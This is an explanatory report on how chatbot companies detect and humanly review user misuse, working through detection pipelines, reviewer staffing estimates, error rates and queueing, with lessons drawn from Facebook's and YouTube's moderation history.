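# Human Review of AI Misuse: Staffing, Workload and Error Rates

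## How an AI company reviews misuse

In human review of AI misuse, a chatbot company's employees read conversations that software has marked as suspicious and decide what to do about the user. Misuse means any use of an AI system that breaks the provider's rules or the law, such as fraud, planning violence or producing child sexual abuse material. Providers publish their rules. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, warns in its *Usage policies*, in force in their present form since 20 November 2026, that users who break the rules can lose access.

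People cannot read every conversation to enforce rules against misuse, because ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users a week. Software scans the conversations, and people review a small part of what it flags. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that "a small team" reviews the cases of users who seem to be planning to harm others. Anyone who runs or evaluates such an operation therefore needs to know what share of serious misuse a small team can find, judge correctly and act on in time.

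### The path of one conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes how the company handles conversations about violence, from the first message to the appeal. As a hypothetical example, a man has lost his job. Over three weeks, he complains to ChatGPT about his former manager, asks when the office car park usually empties, and one night asks how to hurt someone without leaving evidence.

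The model is the first safeguard. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions, tactics or planning help that could meaningfully enable violence, but lets it discuss violence as history, news or fiction. So ChatGPT probably answers the question about the car park and refuses the last one. The training is less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might at first point a suicidal user to a hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Even if ChatGPT refuses, the man still has whatever intention he had before he asked.

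For that reason a second layer, an automated scan, looks at what users write and how they behave. OpenAI lists four kinds of tool by name:

- A classifier is a model that scores content for one kind of violation and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, builds its classifiers out of Claude models and runs several at once, each looking for a different harm, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).
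- A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Given a policy and a conversation, it can consider whether the one breaks the other, at a higher computing cost than a simple score.
- Hash matching reduces an uploaded file to a short digital fingerprint, the hash, and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. It can find only what somebody has already catalogued. To catch new images OpenAI also runs a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, over every image that users upload or generate, as it explained in OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).
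- A blocklist is a plain list of terms, links or other items that the system stops or marks on sight.

A hit produces a flag, which marks a conversation or account for further attention. User reports can also produce flags. A flag indicates only a suspicion, since a crime novelist could ask the man's last question word for word. OpenAI says it brings in people because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance.

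Flags first go through triage, which sorts them into those dismissed, those acted on automatically and those sent to a person, and orders the last group by urgency. The public accounts are vaguest about this step. OpenAI's April description reads as though trained staff assess every flagged account or conversation, but its *Transparency & content moderation*, updated six days later, says only that its team "may review flagged content". The weaker wording fits better with the report OpenAI filed for 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. That report describes a system that keeps a history of each account's violations and sends warnings without human help. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic page, describes a similar approach in which rules and thresholds trigger automatic action, while people audit the automated systems and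 decide edge cases. Many flags therefore probably never reach a human reader, though none of these accounts gives a share.

Suppose the flag on the dismissed employee reaches a reviewer, a person who reads flagged content and decides what to do about it. At OpenAI the reviewer works inside a secured system with limited access to user information, and looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. The car park question starts to matter only at this point. The reviewer can then dismiss the case, move it down the queue as low risk, find a violation, or escalate the case to colleagues for closer study.

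OpenAI's penalties rise in steps, starting with a warning. It can also limit what an account may do or share, and it considers past violations when choosing a penalty. In November 2026 it added a step for users who ask for material that sexualises children. They now get a warning screen, a pointer to specialised support and a 24-hour suspension, and repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). The company claims zero tolerance for violence. When its reviewers find a bannable offence, it aims to cut off access at once, close the person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's 2024 report said that violations that can lead to termination typically come out of manual review.

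In a few cases, OpenAI sees signs of serious real-world harm, and a more specialised group investigates and rates the risk against structured criteria. If that group finds an imminent and credible risk to others, the company makes a referral, which means it reports the user to the police without being asked. OpenAI keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never spell out the target, means and timing of an attack in a chat. Referral drew wide attention in 2026 after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, by a person whose account OpenAI had earlier banned without telling the police. The company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of that year (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

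Companies also give the authorities information in two other ways, which are more common than referrals and easy to mistake for them. First, governments demand user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 620 requests for account data without content, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. Second, US law obliges companies to report child sexual abuse material that they come across to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a national clearing house. OpenAI sent it 126,597 reports in the same six months. A referral requires an open-ended judgement about future danger, which the company does not make in either of these cases.

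The last stage is the appeal. A banned user can ask OpenAI to reconsider, and according to the company's 2024 account, a human agent reads the request. If the appeal succeeds, the company reverses the penalty. Appeals can correct wrongful bans but not missed misuse, because nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly dismisses a real case.

### How this differs from moderating social media

Most of what is known about reviewing content at scale comes from social media, but chatbots differ from social media in ways that affect nearly every step above.

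People who see a public post can report it, but an ordinary chat has no reader except the user, so the company depends on its own detection. The exceptions are ChatGPT conversations shared by link and customised versions of the chatbot that users publish, which OpenAI scans and lets others report. In a private chat only the user can file a report, and users are unlikely to report their own plans. They can usefully report harmful answers from the model, but that channel may not work well either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, tested it with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, and wrote in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that all but one of its reports went unanswered. Twenty reports from one account make a small test, but nothing in it suggests that user reports could replace the company's own scanning.

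Reviewing a chat also intrudes on the user's privacy, which moderating a public post does not. The reviewer may be reading a confession, a medical worry or a draft novel, and most flagged users may have done nothing wrong. In August 2025 OpenAI cited the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not referring cases of self-harm to the police. Under a later policy for teenagers, the company may notify a parent if its systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress on an account linked to the parent's, but it does not share the conversation.

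A chatbot reviewer often has to work out what a person means to do from an exchange that may run to hundreds of messages, most of them innocent, whereas a social media moderator mostly decides whether a single picture or sentence breaks a rule. OpenAI notes that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern within one conversation or across several. To address part of this problem, Anthropic has built a tool it calls hierarchical summarisation, which summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together to reveal account-level misuse that is visible only in aggregate, such as an automated propaganda campaign. Anthropic applies it to possible cyberattacks and to Claude's ability to operate a computer.

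Finally, the harm usually happens outside the chatbot. Taking down a post stops people from seeing it, which is often most of what a moderator can hope for. Closing the dismissed employee's account ends his access to the chatbot, but he still has his grievance, his plan and anything he has already learned. In the gravest cases, a ban may therefore do little, and the important decision is whether to tell someone outside the company. Reviewers also seldom find out whether they were right, because they can't tell from inside the system whether a man changed his mind or was never going to act.

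On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine rather than a social network. The designation brings it under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

### Reviewers, investigators and raters

AI companies use the phrase "human review" for several kinds of work, and a headcount means little until one knows which kind it covers.

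Safety reviewers take flags from a queue and judge whether a user has broken the rules. They have the authority to act on the user's account.

Investigators start from a tip or their own suspicion and pursue organised actors such as fraud rings and propaganda operations. They may spend a long time on one network of accounts. In its 2024 report, OpenAI described investigators who search particular services for particular harms, such as scams. At Anthropic, a threat intelligence group looks for misuse that existing detection may miss. It compares odd spikes in account activity with normal patterns, checks internal data against outside reports, and watches the forums and messaging channels where attackers gather.

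Raters, often contractors, help train the model by comparing answers and marking the better one. The company uses their choices to adjust how the model responds, which OpenAI describes as aligning the model "to human preferences". A rater may well read disturbing text, but rates the quality of the answer and has no power to ban anybody or call the police. OpenAI also uses the term "human raters" for people who periodically check whether its moderation systems are accurate.

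A staffing ratio is the number of users, or preferably flags, per full-time reviewer. It should count only the first group, because including the raters could make an understaffed operation look well staffed.

### The number of users and the measures of success

User figures for the main chatbots come from more than one source. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compiled them in October 2026, and Rijo's (2026) *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* gives a newer figure for Google's Gemini, taken from its parent company's quarterly results.

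| Chatbot | Users | Date of figure | Who counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week | September 2026 | OpenAI | The News in Data |
| Gemini | over 1 billion a month | October 2026 | Google's parent, Alphabet | Rijo |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month | May 2025 | Meta | The News in Data |
| Claude | about 245 million a month | May 2026 | Sensor Tower (estimate) | The News in Data |
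| Grok | 117 million a month | March 2026 | SpaceX share-sale filing | The News in Data |

A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than it looks. Outside estimates can also be well below the companies' own figures. In May, the market research firm Sensor Tower put Gemini at 662 million monthly users, when Google was announcing 900 million. OpenAI's researchers have counted separate logins and, for people who do not log in, browser cookies, so someone with two accounts or two devices may be counted twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. This matters less for reviewers' workload, which arrives as conversations and flags, than for bans, because a banned person with a second account can switch to it.

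Several rates describe how well the review process works. As an invented example, suppose a company scans 10,000 conversations, 10 of which involve misuse, and its software flags 50, 8 of which involve misuse.

- The base rate is the share of all conversations or accounts that really are misuse of the kind sought: 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%.
- The miss rate is the share of real misuse that a system or reviewer fails to catch: 2 in 10, or 20%.
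- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system wrongly flags: 42 in 9,990, or about 0.4%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are misuse: 8 in 50, or 16%.

Even with a false-positive rate under half a percent, five flags in six are false alarms. Better tools can improve precision without missing more abuse. Technopolis News reported that in early tests of an image classifier OpenAI released in November 2026, partner companies got 48% fewer flags and still caught the same number of abusive images. Each flag was therefore about twice as likely to be right. The overturn rate, which is measured at the end of the process, is the share of appeals against enforcement that end in a reversal.

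To stop misuse, a company must find it, judge it correctly and act in time, so the success rates of the three steps multiply. If software flagged 80% of serious misuse, reviewers judged 80% of those cases correctly and the company acted in time on 80% of the correct judgements, the company would stop about 51% of serious misuse (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The share that software flags is the hardest to establish, because the company has no list of the misuse the software missed.

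## Estimating the workload: base rates, thresholds and reviewer hours

To work out how many reviewers it needs, a company has to estimate how many flags its software will send them and how long each takes to read. The false-positive rate alone can plausibly change the number of reviewers needed fiftyfold. AI companies publish few of the figures needed for these estimates, so the example below relies on assumptions.

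### From conversations to reviewers

Imagine a chatbot company whose software scans every conversation once. All six inputs are assumed round numbers.

| Input | Symbol | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a week | N | 1 billion |
| Base rate of serious harm | b | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of harmful conversations flagged | r | 95% |
| False-positive rate | f | 0.1% |
| Minutes to read one flag | m | 5 |
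| Reading hours per reviewer per week | h | 30 |

Of the billion conversations, 10,000 are seriously harmful. The software flags 9,500 of them and misses 500. (Researchers call the share caught "recall"; it is one minus the miss rate.) The other 999,990,000 conversations are harmless, and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of those, or 999,990. In symbols:

- flags = N × b × r + N × (1 − b) × f
- precision = (N × b × r) ÷ flags
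- reviewers = (flags × m) ÷ (60 × h)

That gives about 1.01 million flags a week, with a precision of 0.94%. At five minutes per flag, one reviewer gets through 360 in 30 hours, so the company needs about 2,800 reviewers. Each of them would find three or four real cases a week.

False alarms outnumber real cases by even more than in the earlier example, because there are now about 100,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to medical testing, where even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

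A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate of the data it was measured on. On a test set in which half the conversations are harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, measured a large drop of this kind when they moved hate-speech detectors from curated test sets to a random sample of Nigerian tweets.

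A better detector might still catch 95% of harmful conversations but wrongly flag only 0.001% of harmless ones. False flags would then fall to about 10,000 and total flags to about 19,500. Precision would rise to 49%, and about 54 reviewers could do the work.

### What a higher threshold costs

A company can cut false flags by raising its classifier's threshold, but the classifier then also misses real cases that score just below the new threshold, so r falls along with f. Going from 2,800 reviewers to 54 without losing some of the 9,500 real cases therefore requires a better detector.

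Tonneau and colleagues measured this trade-off for hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, where about 0.16% of posts were hateful. If moderators read the 1% of posts with the highest scores, about 9,200 a day, they would see 60% of the hateful ones. To see 76%, they would have to read 10% of all posts. The additional 83,000 posts a day would contain roughly 240 hateful ones, or one in 350. At five minutes per post, finding each additional case would take 29 hours of reading, which is nearly a reviewer's whole week.

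The exact percentages are imprecise because the random sample contained only 49 hateful posts, but *HateDay* (2024) found a similar or worse trade-off across a range of languages and countries. In most of them, reading 1% of a day's tweets caught only 20–40% of the hateful ones, and catching more than 80% required reading at least 10% of all tweets. Both studies tested models that are now at least two years old, and current models would probably do better at any given workload. The last few hateful posts are still likely to take the most reviewing to find, because they look most like ordinary conversation.

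Whether 29 hours per case is too much depends on the harm. A company might well spend that long to find a planned shooting, but would be unlikely to do so to find an insult. It therefore makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of misuse.

### Adding a second automated stage

The company could also keep its original detector and put another model, the filter, between the detector and the reviewers. If the filter removes 99% of the false flags and mistakenly removes 10% of the true ones, about 10,000 false flags and 8,550 true ones remain.

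| Set-up | Flags for reviewers | Precision | Reviewers | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1,009,490 | 0.9% | 2,804 | 500 |
| Better detector | 19,500 | 49% | 54 | 500 |
| Original detector plus filter | 18,550 | 46% | 52 | 1,450 |

The filter saves about as many reviewers as the better detector, but with 950 more missed cases a week. It is probably easier to build, because it reads only the million or so conversations that the detector has flagged and can therefore use a slower, more capable model. The detector has to scan a billion conversations, so it must be cheap to run.

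Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They were looking for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small, cheap model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model then rated the rest. In their checks, the screener kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The stronger model could not catch the relevant ones that the screener removed, because it never saw them.

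The weak point of the example is the 99% figure, which has to hold for conversations the detector has already wrongly flagged, and those are harder than average to classify. If the detector flags a novelist's murder scene as a real plan, the filter may well do the same. Suppose the filter wrongly passes only 1% of ordinary harmless conversations but 20% of the detector's false flags. Then about 200,000 false flags reach the reviewers, and the company needs about 580 people instead of 52. Testing the filter on random conversations would not reveal this problem. The two stages are especially likely to share mistakes when they were trained on similar examples or are the same model with different instructions.

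*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) searched chatbot conversations for hostility towards the assistant, using a general content-moderation model and a lexicon of telltale phrases. At least one of the two flagged 6.8% of conversations, which would be 68 million in a billion. Of the messages that the moderation model flagged, 8.1% were hostile to the assistant, which is about 11 false flags for every true one. Where both detectors flagged a message, the figure was 35%, which is about two false flags for every true one. Agreement helped, but the filter in the example has to reduce the ratio from 105 to just over one. Requiring agreement also missed coercive messages that contained no toxic language, because only the lexicon flagged them.

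A company can at least check what its filter discards. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains why this is harder than checking precision. People can estimate precision by labeling a random sample of flags, but to estimate misses they have to search content that the system passed, where violations are rare. As a rule of thumb, estimating a rate p to within a relative standard error c takes a sample of about 1 ÷ (p × c²). In the example, one in every 1,043 flags that the filter discards is a real case. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 20% takes about 26,000 readings, or 72 weeks of one reviewer's time. Only one in two million unflagged conversations is a case the detector missed, so estimating that rate with the same relative error would take a sample of 50 million.

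### When the queue falls behind

The formulas give the staff needed for an average week. Suppose 20,000 flags arrive each week and the team can read 19,000. The shortfall is less than three reviewers' work, and nobody may notice it at first. After ten weeks, 10,000 flags are waiting. If reviewers read them in order of arrival, a new flag waits 10,000 ÷ 19,000 of a week, or almost four days. If the dismissed employee from the earlier example asks on a Monday morning how to hurt someone, a reviewer won't open the flag until late on Thursday. Three more reviewers would stop the backlog from growing, but it would take about six more to clear it over the following ten weeks.

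Delays build up before the load exceeds capacity, because flags arrive unevenly and a busy team has little spare time to absorb a surge. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review queues before making them. In one simulation, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas without adding staff raised their utilisation (the share of their available time spent on cases) from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from a case's arrival to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

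Simple queueing models, in which waiting time is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − utilisation), predict a similar increase, of ninefold. Makhijani and colleagues caution that Facebook's real queues violate the usual assumptions, which is why they use simulations. Still, a company with enough flags to fill all the time of 54 reviewers should hire more than 54. If it plans for them to be busy 85% of the time, it needs 64.

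A small team of 54 people who each read for 30 hours a week also has, on average, fewer than ten reviewers on duty at any hour of the day or night. Those few must cover every language and every kind of harm. At Facebook, reviewers could take only the cases they had the skills for, so one queue could grow while reviewers on another had time to spare.

### Putting urgent cases first

Most of the harm from delay is avoidable if reviewers open the most dangerous cases first. Makhijani and colleagues tested a formula of this form:

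- priority = estimated probability of escalation + α × a term that grows with waiting time

When α is zero, cases are ranked only by estimated probability. A larger α moves older cases up the queue. In the simulations, raising α made the cases that needed escalation wait longer but reduced the share of all cases that missed their deadline. A company has to decide which of these delays matters more, and a small α seems right for threats to life.

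Priority ordering adds no capacity, however. If the overloaded team above ranks strictly by urgency, it reads the top 19,000 flags each week promptly and never reaches the other 1,000. After ten weeks the backlog is still 10,000 flags, now made up of the lowest-ranked ones, and some are more than two months old. The average delay for the flags that reviewers read is short, so a manager has to check the age of the unread flags to see the problem.

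Makhijani and colleagues warn that strict ranking can starve a queue in this way. One remedy is to reserve a share of reviewers' time for lower-priority work. They compared strict ranking of three groups of cases with a scheme that guaranteed the middle group 40% of reviewers' time. When reviewers were scarce, strict ranking prevented more harm for the time spent. With more reviewers, the guarantee did better, partly because strict ranking put a group with many valuable cases last.

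On a chatbot, ranking cases wrongly does more damage than reviewing them slowly. If a model underrates a serious case, the case goes to the bottom of the queue and stays there when the system is overloaded. OpenAI described this kind of error in August 2025, when it said that content had slipped past ChatGPT's automatic blocks usually because a classifier underestimated its severity. Facebook could also rank a post by how many people were likely to see it, but a private chat has no audience, so its rank has to come from a guess about what the user will do. It would be sensible for reviewers to read a small random sample from the bottom of the queue every week, even when they are behind.

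### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time by a factor of two and recalculates the number of reviewers for both detectors.

| Change | Original detector (0.1% false positives) | Better detector (0.001%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,804 | 54 |
| Twice as many conversations | 5,608 | 108 |
| Twice the minutes per flag, or half the reading hours | 5,608 | 108 |
| Twice the false-positive rate | 5,582 | 82 |
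| Twice the base rate | 2,831 | 81 |
| Half the share of harm caught | 2,791 | 41 |

With the original detector, the amount of serious misuse hardly affects staffing. If misuse doubled, the workload would rise by 1%, which a manager would take for normal variation. With the better detector, it would rise by 50%, which people would notice.

The last row is the most worrying because a company that catches half as much harm needs fewer reviewers, and its shorter queue looks like an improvement. A short queue is therefore not evidence that a company finds most of the misuse on its service, and neither is high precision. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network's labels were right 84% of the time but covered only 22% of the harmful posts.

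False-positive rates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more between systems, so they usually affect the estimate most. Reading hours vary much less, though 30 a week can easily be too high. Makhijani and colleagues point out that productive hours often fall short of paid hours, and they tried to measure the gap by looking for periods without mouse or keyboard activity. Holidays, illness and training reduce reading hours further. If each reviewer is away for seven weeks a year, the estimate rises from 2,804 reviewers to about 3,240.

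Staffing depends on the mean time per flag, and at Facebook handling times ranged from a few seconds to many minutes. If nine flags in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 41, the mean is five minutes, although a manager who watches a typical case would guess one. The mean will probably rise as the software improves, because a filter removes the obvious false alarms first and leaves the ambiguous conversations. If the 18,550 flags that remain after filtering take 15 minutes each, the company needs 155 reviewers rather than 52. Second opinions add to the workload. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) proposes having a language model rate the same content as a person and bringing in one or more additional people when the two disagree. This may improve decisions, but every disagreement requires at least one more reading.

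Some measures reduce the time reviewers need. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) describes grouping near-identical items so that reviewers judge them together, and pointing reviewers to the part of a video that probably contains the violation. A chatbot company could do something similar by combining all flags on one account into a single case and marking the messages that triggered them. The reviewer would still need to read enough of the surrounding conversation to understand those messages.

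### Published base rates

The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption. The best published figures cannot confirm it because they cover users in distress or under a chatbot's influence, rather than misuse. Those figures are OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT, published in October 2025, and Sharma and colleagues' measurements of Claude conversations from one week of December 2025.

| Measure | Rate | Source |
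|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | OpenAI |
| Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | OpenAI |
| Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | OpenAI |
| Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Sharma and colleagues |
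| Conversations with signs of severe vulnerability | about 0.3% | Sharma and colleagues |

These small percentages represent many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its figures, so 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning. If the rate has stayed the same, the 1.2 billion users of September 2026 would include 1.8 million such people. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with severe vulnerability.

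Reviewing every OpenAI user who shows signs of suicidal planning, 1.8 million a week, would occupy 5,000 people, even with a perfect detector and five minutes per user. This helps explain why companies handle most such cases automatically. Anthropic explained in December 2025 that when its classifier detects a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, Claude's website shows the user a banner with helplines. By contrast, when a user claims to be under 18, which Anthropic's rules do not allow, the classifier flags the account for review. The workload formula should include only the types of flags that people review.

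The published rates are little help for planned violence, fraud and other misuse. Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent, which are the ones a misuse team looks for. OpenAI's figures cover none of these kinds of misuse. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, published in May 2026, describes improvements in how the model handles suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but gives no new rates.

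OpenAI warns that its own estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Rare events are hard to count because they require very large samples. By the rule of thumb above, estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 20% would take a random sample of 2.5 million conversations, or about 7,000 weeks of one reviewer's time. A company will naturally use a model instead, but then the model's errors affect the estimate. If the company in the example counted every flag from its detector as misuse, it would put the base rate at 0.1%, a hundred times too high. To correct the count for the detector's precision, it would need people to label a sample of the flags.

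The rate also depends on whether it is counted per message, per conversation or per user. OpenAI's rate of suicidal signs is three times as high per user as per message, even though the per-message figure also includes implicit signs. A rate per conversation misses patterns that appear only across several chats. OpenAI's May 2026 update addresses this with short, temporary notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next. Reviewers have more to read in each case when they judge whole accounts.

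### Why users per reviewer is a weak measure

Journalists and critics often divide a company's users by its reviewers, since these may be the only two numbers they can get. Suppose the billion conversations in the example come from 200 million users. The company needs one reviewer for every 71,000 users with the original detector and one for every 3.7 million with the better one. By this ratio, the company looks about fifty times worse with the better detector, even though both systems miss the same 500 cases and both teams are the right size for the number of flags they review.

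The number of users is a poor guide to the number of conversations. One person may ask a single question a week while another talks to the chatbot all day. The user count may also include duplicates and cover more than one product. CTV News reported that when OpenAI announced more than a billion active users in July 2026, the total included its programming tool Codex and other services as well as ChatGPT.

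Flags per reviewer is a better measure because it can be compared with the number a person can read, which is 360 a week in the example. But a company can quickly lower that ratio by raising its thresholds and missing more misuse. To judge whether a team is large enough, an outsider would need the number of flags sent to reviewers, the average reading time, the age of the oldest unread cases, and an estimate of how much serious misuse never reached the queue.

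## What social media platforms learned about staffing review

Outsiders can rarely get the numbers to judge a chatbot company's review team. Social media companies have disclosed more, partly because EU law now requires the largest platforms to report how many reviewers they have for each language. They have also hired in a hurry, suddenly lost most of their reviewers and, more recently, cut staff on purpose.

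### Facebook's growth to 15,000 reviewers

In about 2009, Facebook had 12 people checking the posts of roughly 100 million users against a single page of rules. Barrett (2020) interviewed one of the 12 for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a study from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The reviewer recalled that the team did not feel overwhelmed, because most users were American students and recent graduates, like the reviewers. By 2010 the team could not keep up with user reports, and Facebook turned to outside contractors, who cost less and gave it more flexibility.

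The fastest hiring of reviewers followed a scandal. In the spring of 2017 a video of a fatal shooting in Cleveland stayed on Facebook for more than two hours, and a live stream of a man in Thailand killing his baby daughter stayed up for about 24 hours. On 3 May Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised to add 3,000 reviewers to the existing 4,500 within a year (Fortune, *Facebook Will Add 3,000 Workers to Monitor Live Video*, 2017). Days later Fortune (2017) doubted that the new staff could do more than "scratch the surface" of the videos that nearly two billion people watched each day.

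The table divides Facebook's users by its reviewers at each date. The 2017 figures are Fortune's and the rest are Barrett's.

| Date | Users | Reviewers | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | 100 million | 12 | 8.3 million |
| 2013 | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 2016 | 1.7 billion | 4,500 | 378,000 |
| May 2017 | nearly 2 billion | 4,500 | 444,000 |
| May 2017, with the promised hires | nearly 2 billion | 7,500 | 267,000 |
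| 2020 | 2.5 billion | 15,000 | 167,000 |

From May 2017 to 2020, the number of users per reviewer fell by more than 60%. The actual drop may be smaller, because the 15,000 reviewers also reviewed Instagram, and the table doesn't include Instagram's users.

The number of flagged items grew too. *Facebook Admits AI Can’t Do Everything Yet and Hires 3,000 Editors* (Rowe, 2017) quotes Zuckerberg's announcement that year, which mentioned "millions of reports" a week. By 2020, users and software together were flagging more than three million items a day, or 21 million a week. A reviewer in 2020 may have had as much to read as one in 2017, even though each reviewer covered far fewer users.

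### Barrett's case for doubling the staff

Three million flags a day works out to 1,400 a week for each of the 15,000 reviewers, about four times the 360 assumed earlier for a chatbot. With 30 hours of reading a week, a reviewer would have 77 seconds for each flag. Some reviewers had less time. Christopher Gray, who worked for a Facebook contractor in Dublin, told Barrett that team leaders expected 30 to 60 seconds per item, or 600 to 800 items a shift. Facebook replied that its contractors did not enforce quotas.

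Barrett's best-known figure is an estimate of 300,000 mistakes a day. Zuckerberg had conceded in November 2018 that reviewers "make the wrong call in more than one out of every 10 cases", and Barrett applied that rate to three million daily flags. The estimate indicates only the rough scale of the errors, because it combines a 2018 error rate with a 2020 flag count and assumes that a person judged every flag. It also counts both harmful posts that stayed up and harmless ones that came down, without separating them. At the one-in-100 rate that Zuckerberg mentioned as a hypothetical improvement, there would still be 30,000 mistakes a day.

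Barrett recommended that Facebook double its number of reviewers to 30,000 and employ them directly. By the same arithmetic, they would have had about two and a half minutes per flag. More time would probably have prevented some mistakes, but Barrett did not measure how many, and some were not caused by haste. In 2016 Facebook took down a famous war photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing an explosion. The picture plainly broke the rule against child nudity, and a reviewer with an hour to decide might also have removed it. Facebook fixed the problem by making an exception for newsworthy images.

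The argument against outsourcing concerned quality as well as fairness. Gray described the training as eight days of cursory slide presentations, while Facebook said preparation was extensive. Contract reviewers also received worse psychological care, although the work can cause lasting trauma, and they spent time arguing with the people who checked their decisions. Barrett called again for an end to outsourcing in a later essay, *It's Past Time to Take Social Media Content Moderation In-House*. The companies outsourced mainly to save money and to be able to expand or shrink quickly. Both advantages would appeal to a chatbot company, particularly if it expects better software to reduce its need for reviewers within a few years.

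### When the reviewers went home

When the pandemic emptied review centres in March 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter feared that reviewers working from home would leak private data, so they took most of them off review work and relied on software. This was close to an experiment in running a platform with very few reviewers, but the effects of having fewer reviewers are hard to isolate because people's online habits changed that spring and the companies kept adjusting their tools.

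YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* explains that the company could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check, which would leave more harmful videos up, or let software remove videos without a human check, which would take down more harmless ones. YouTube chose the second option and accepted the most errors in violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

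Overall removals doubled, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The appeal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

| YouTube | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | 41,000 | 161,000 |
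| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Overturn rate | 25% | 50% |

The overturn rate doubled, but the share of removals that people appealed barely changed, so a manager who watched only the appeal rate would have concluded that accuracy was unchanged. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so an overturn rate of 50% does not mean that half of all removals were wrong. The 161,000 reinstated videos, 1.4% of removals, are closer to a minimum count of errors, and the true error rate could be several times higher.

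YouTube normally gives an account a strike, a formal mark against it, when it removes a video. That spring it sensibly limited the damage by withholding strikes for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident of the violation. By September it was moving back towards human review, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重*, which cites the Financial Times. YouTube's product chief still defended the software, pointing out that 44% of the removed videos had come down before anybody watched them.

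Facebook acted on less suicide and self-injury content after its reviewers went home, although Zuckerberg had said in March that full-time employees would take over the most sensitive material, including suicide and child exploitation. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reported that the company acted on 911,000 pieces of this content on Facebook from April to June, down from 1.7 million in the previous quarter. The figure for the last quarter of 2019 had been 5 million, but most of that earlier fall probably had another cause, because reviewers went home only in mid-March.

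Instagram's drop was steeper. The table's first column comes from Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). The other columns come from two 2020 updates by Guy Rosen, then Facebook's head of integrity, titled *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020*.

| Pieces of content acted on, 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
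|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
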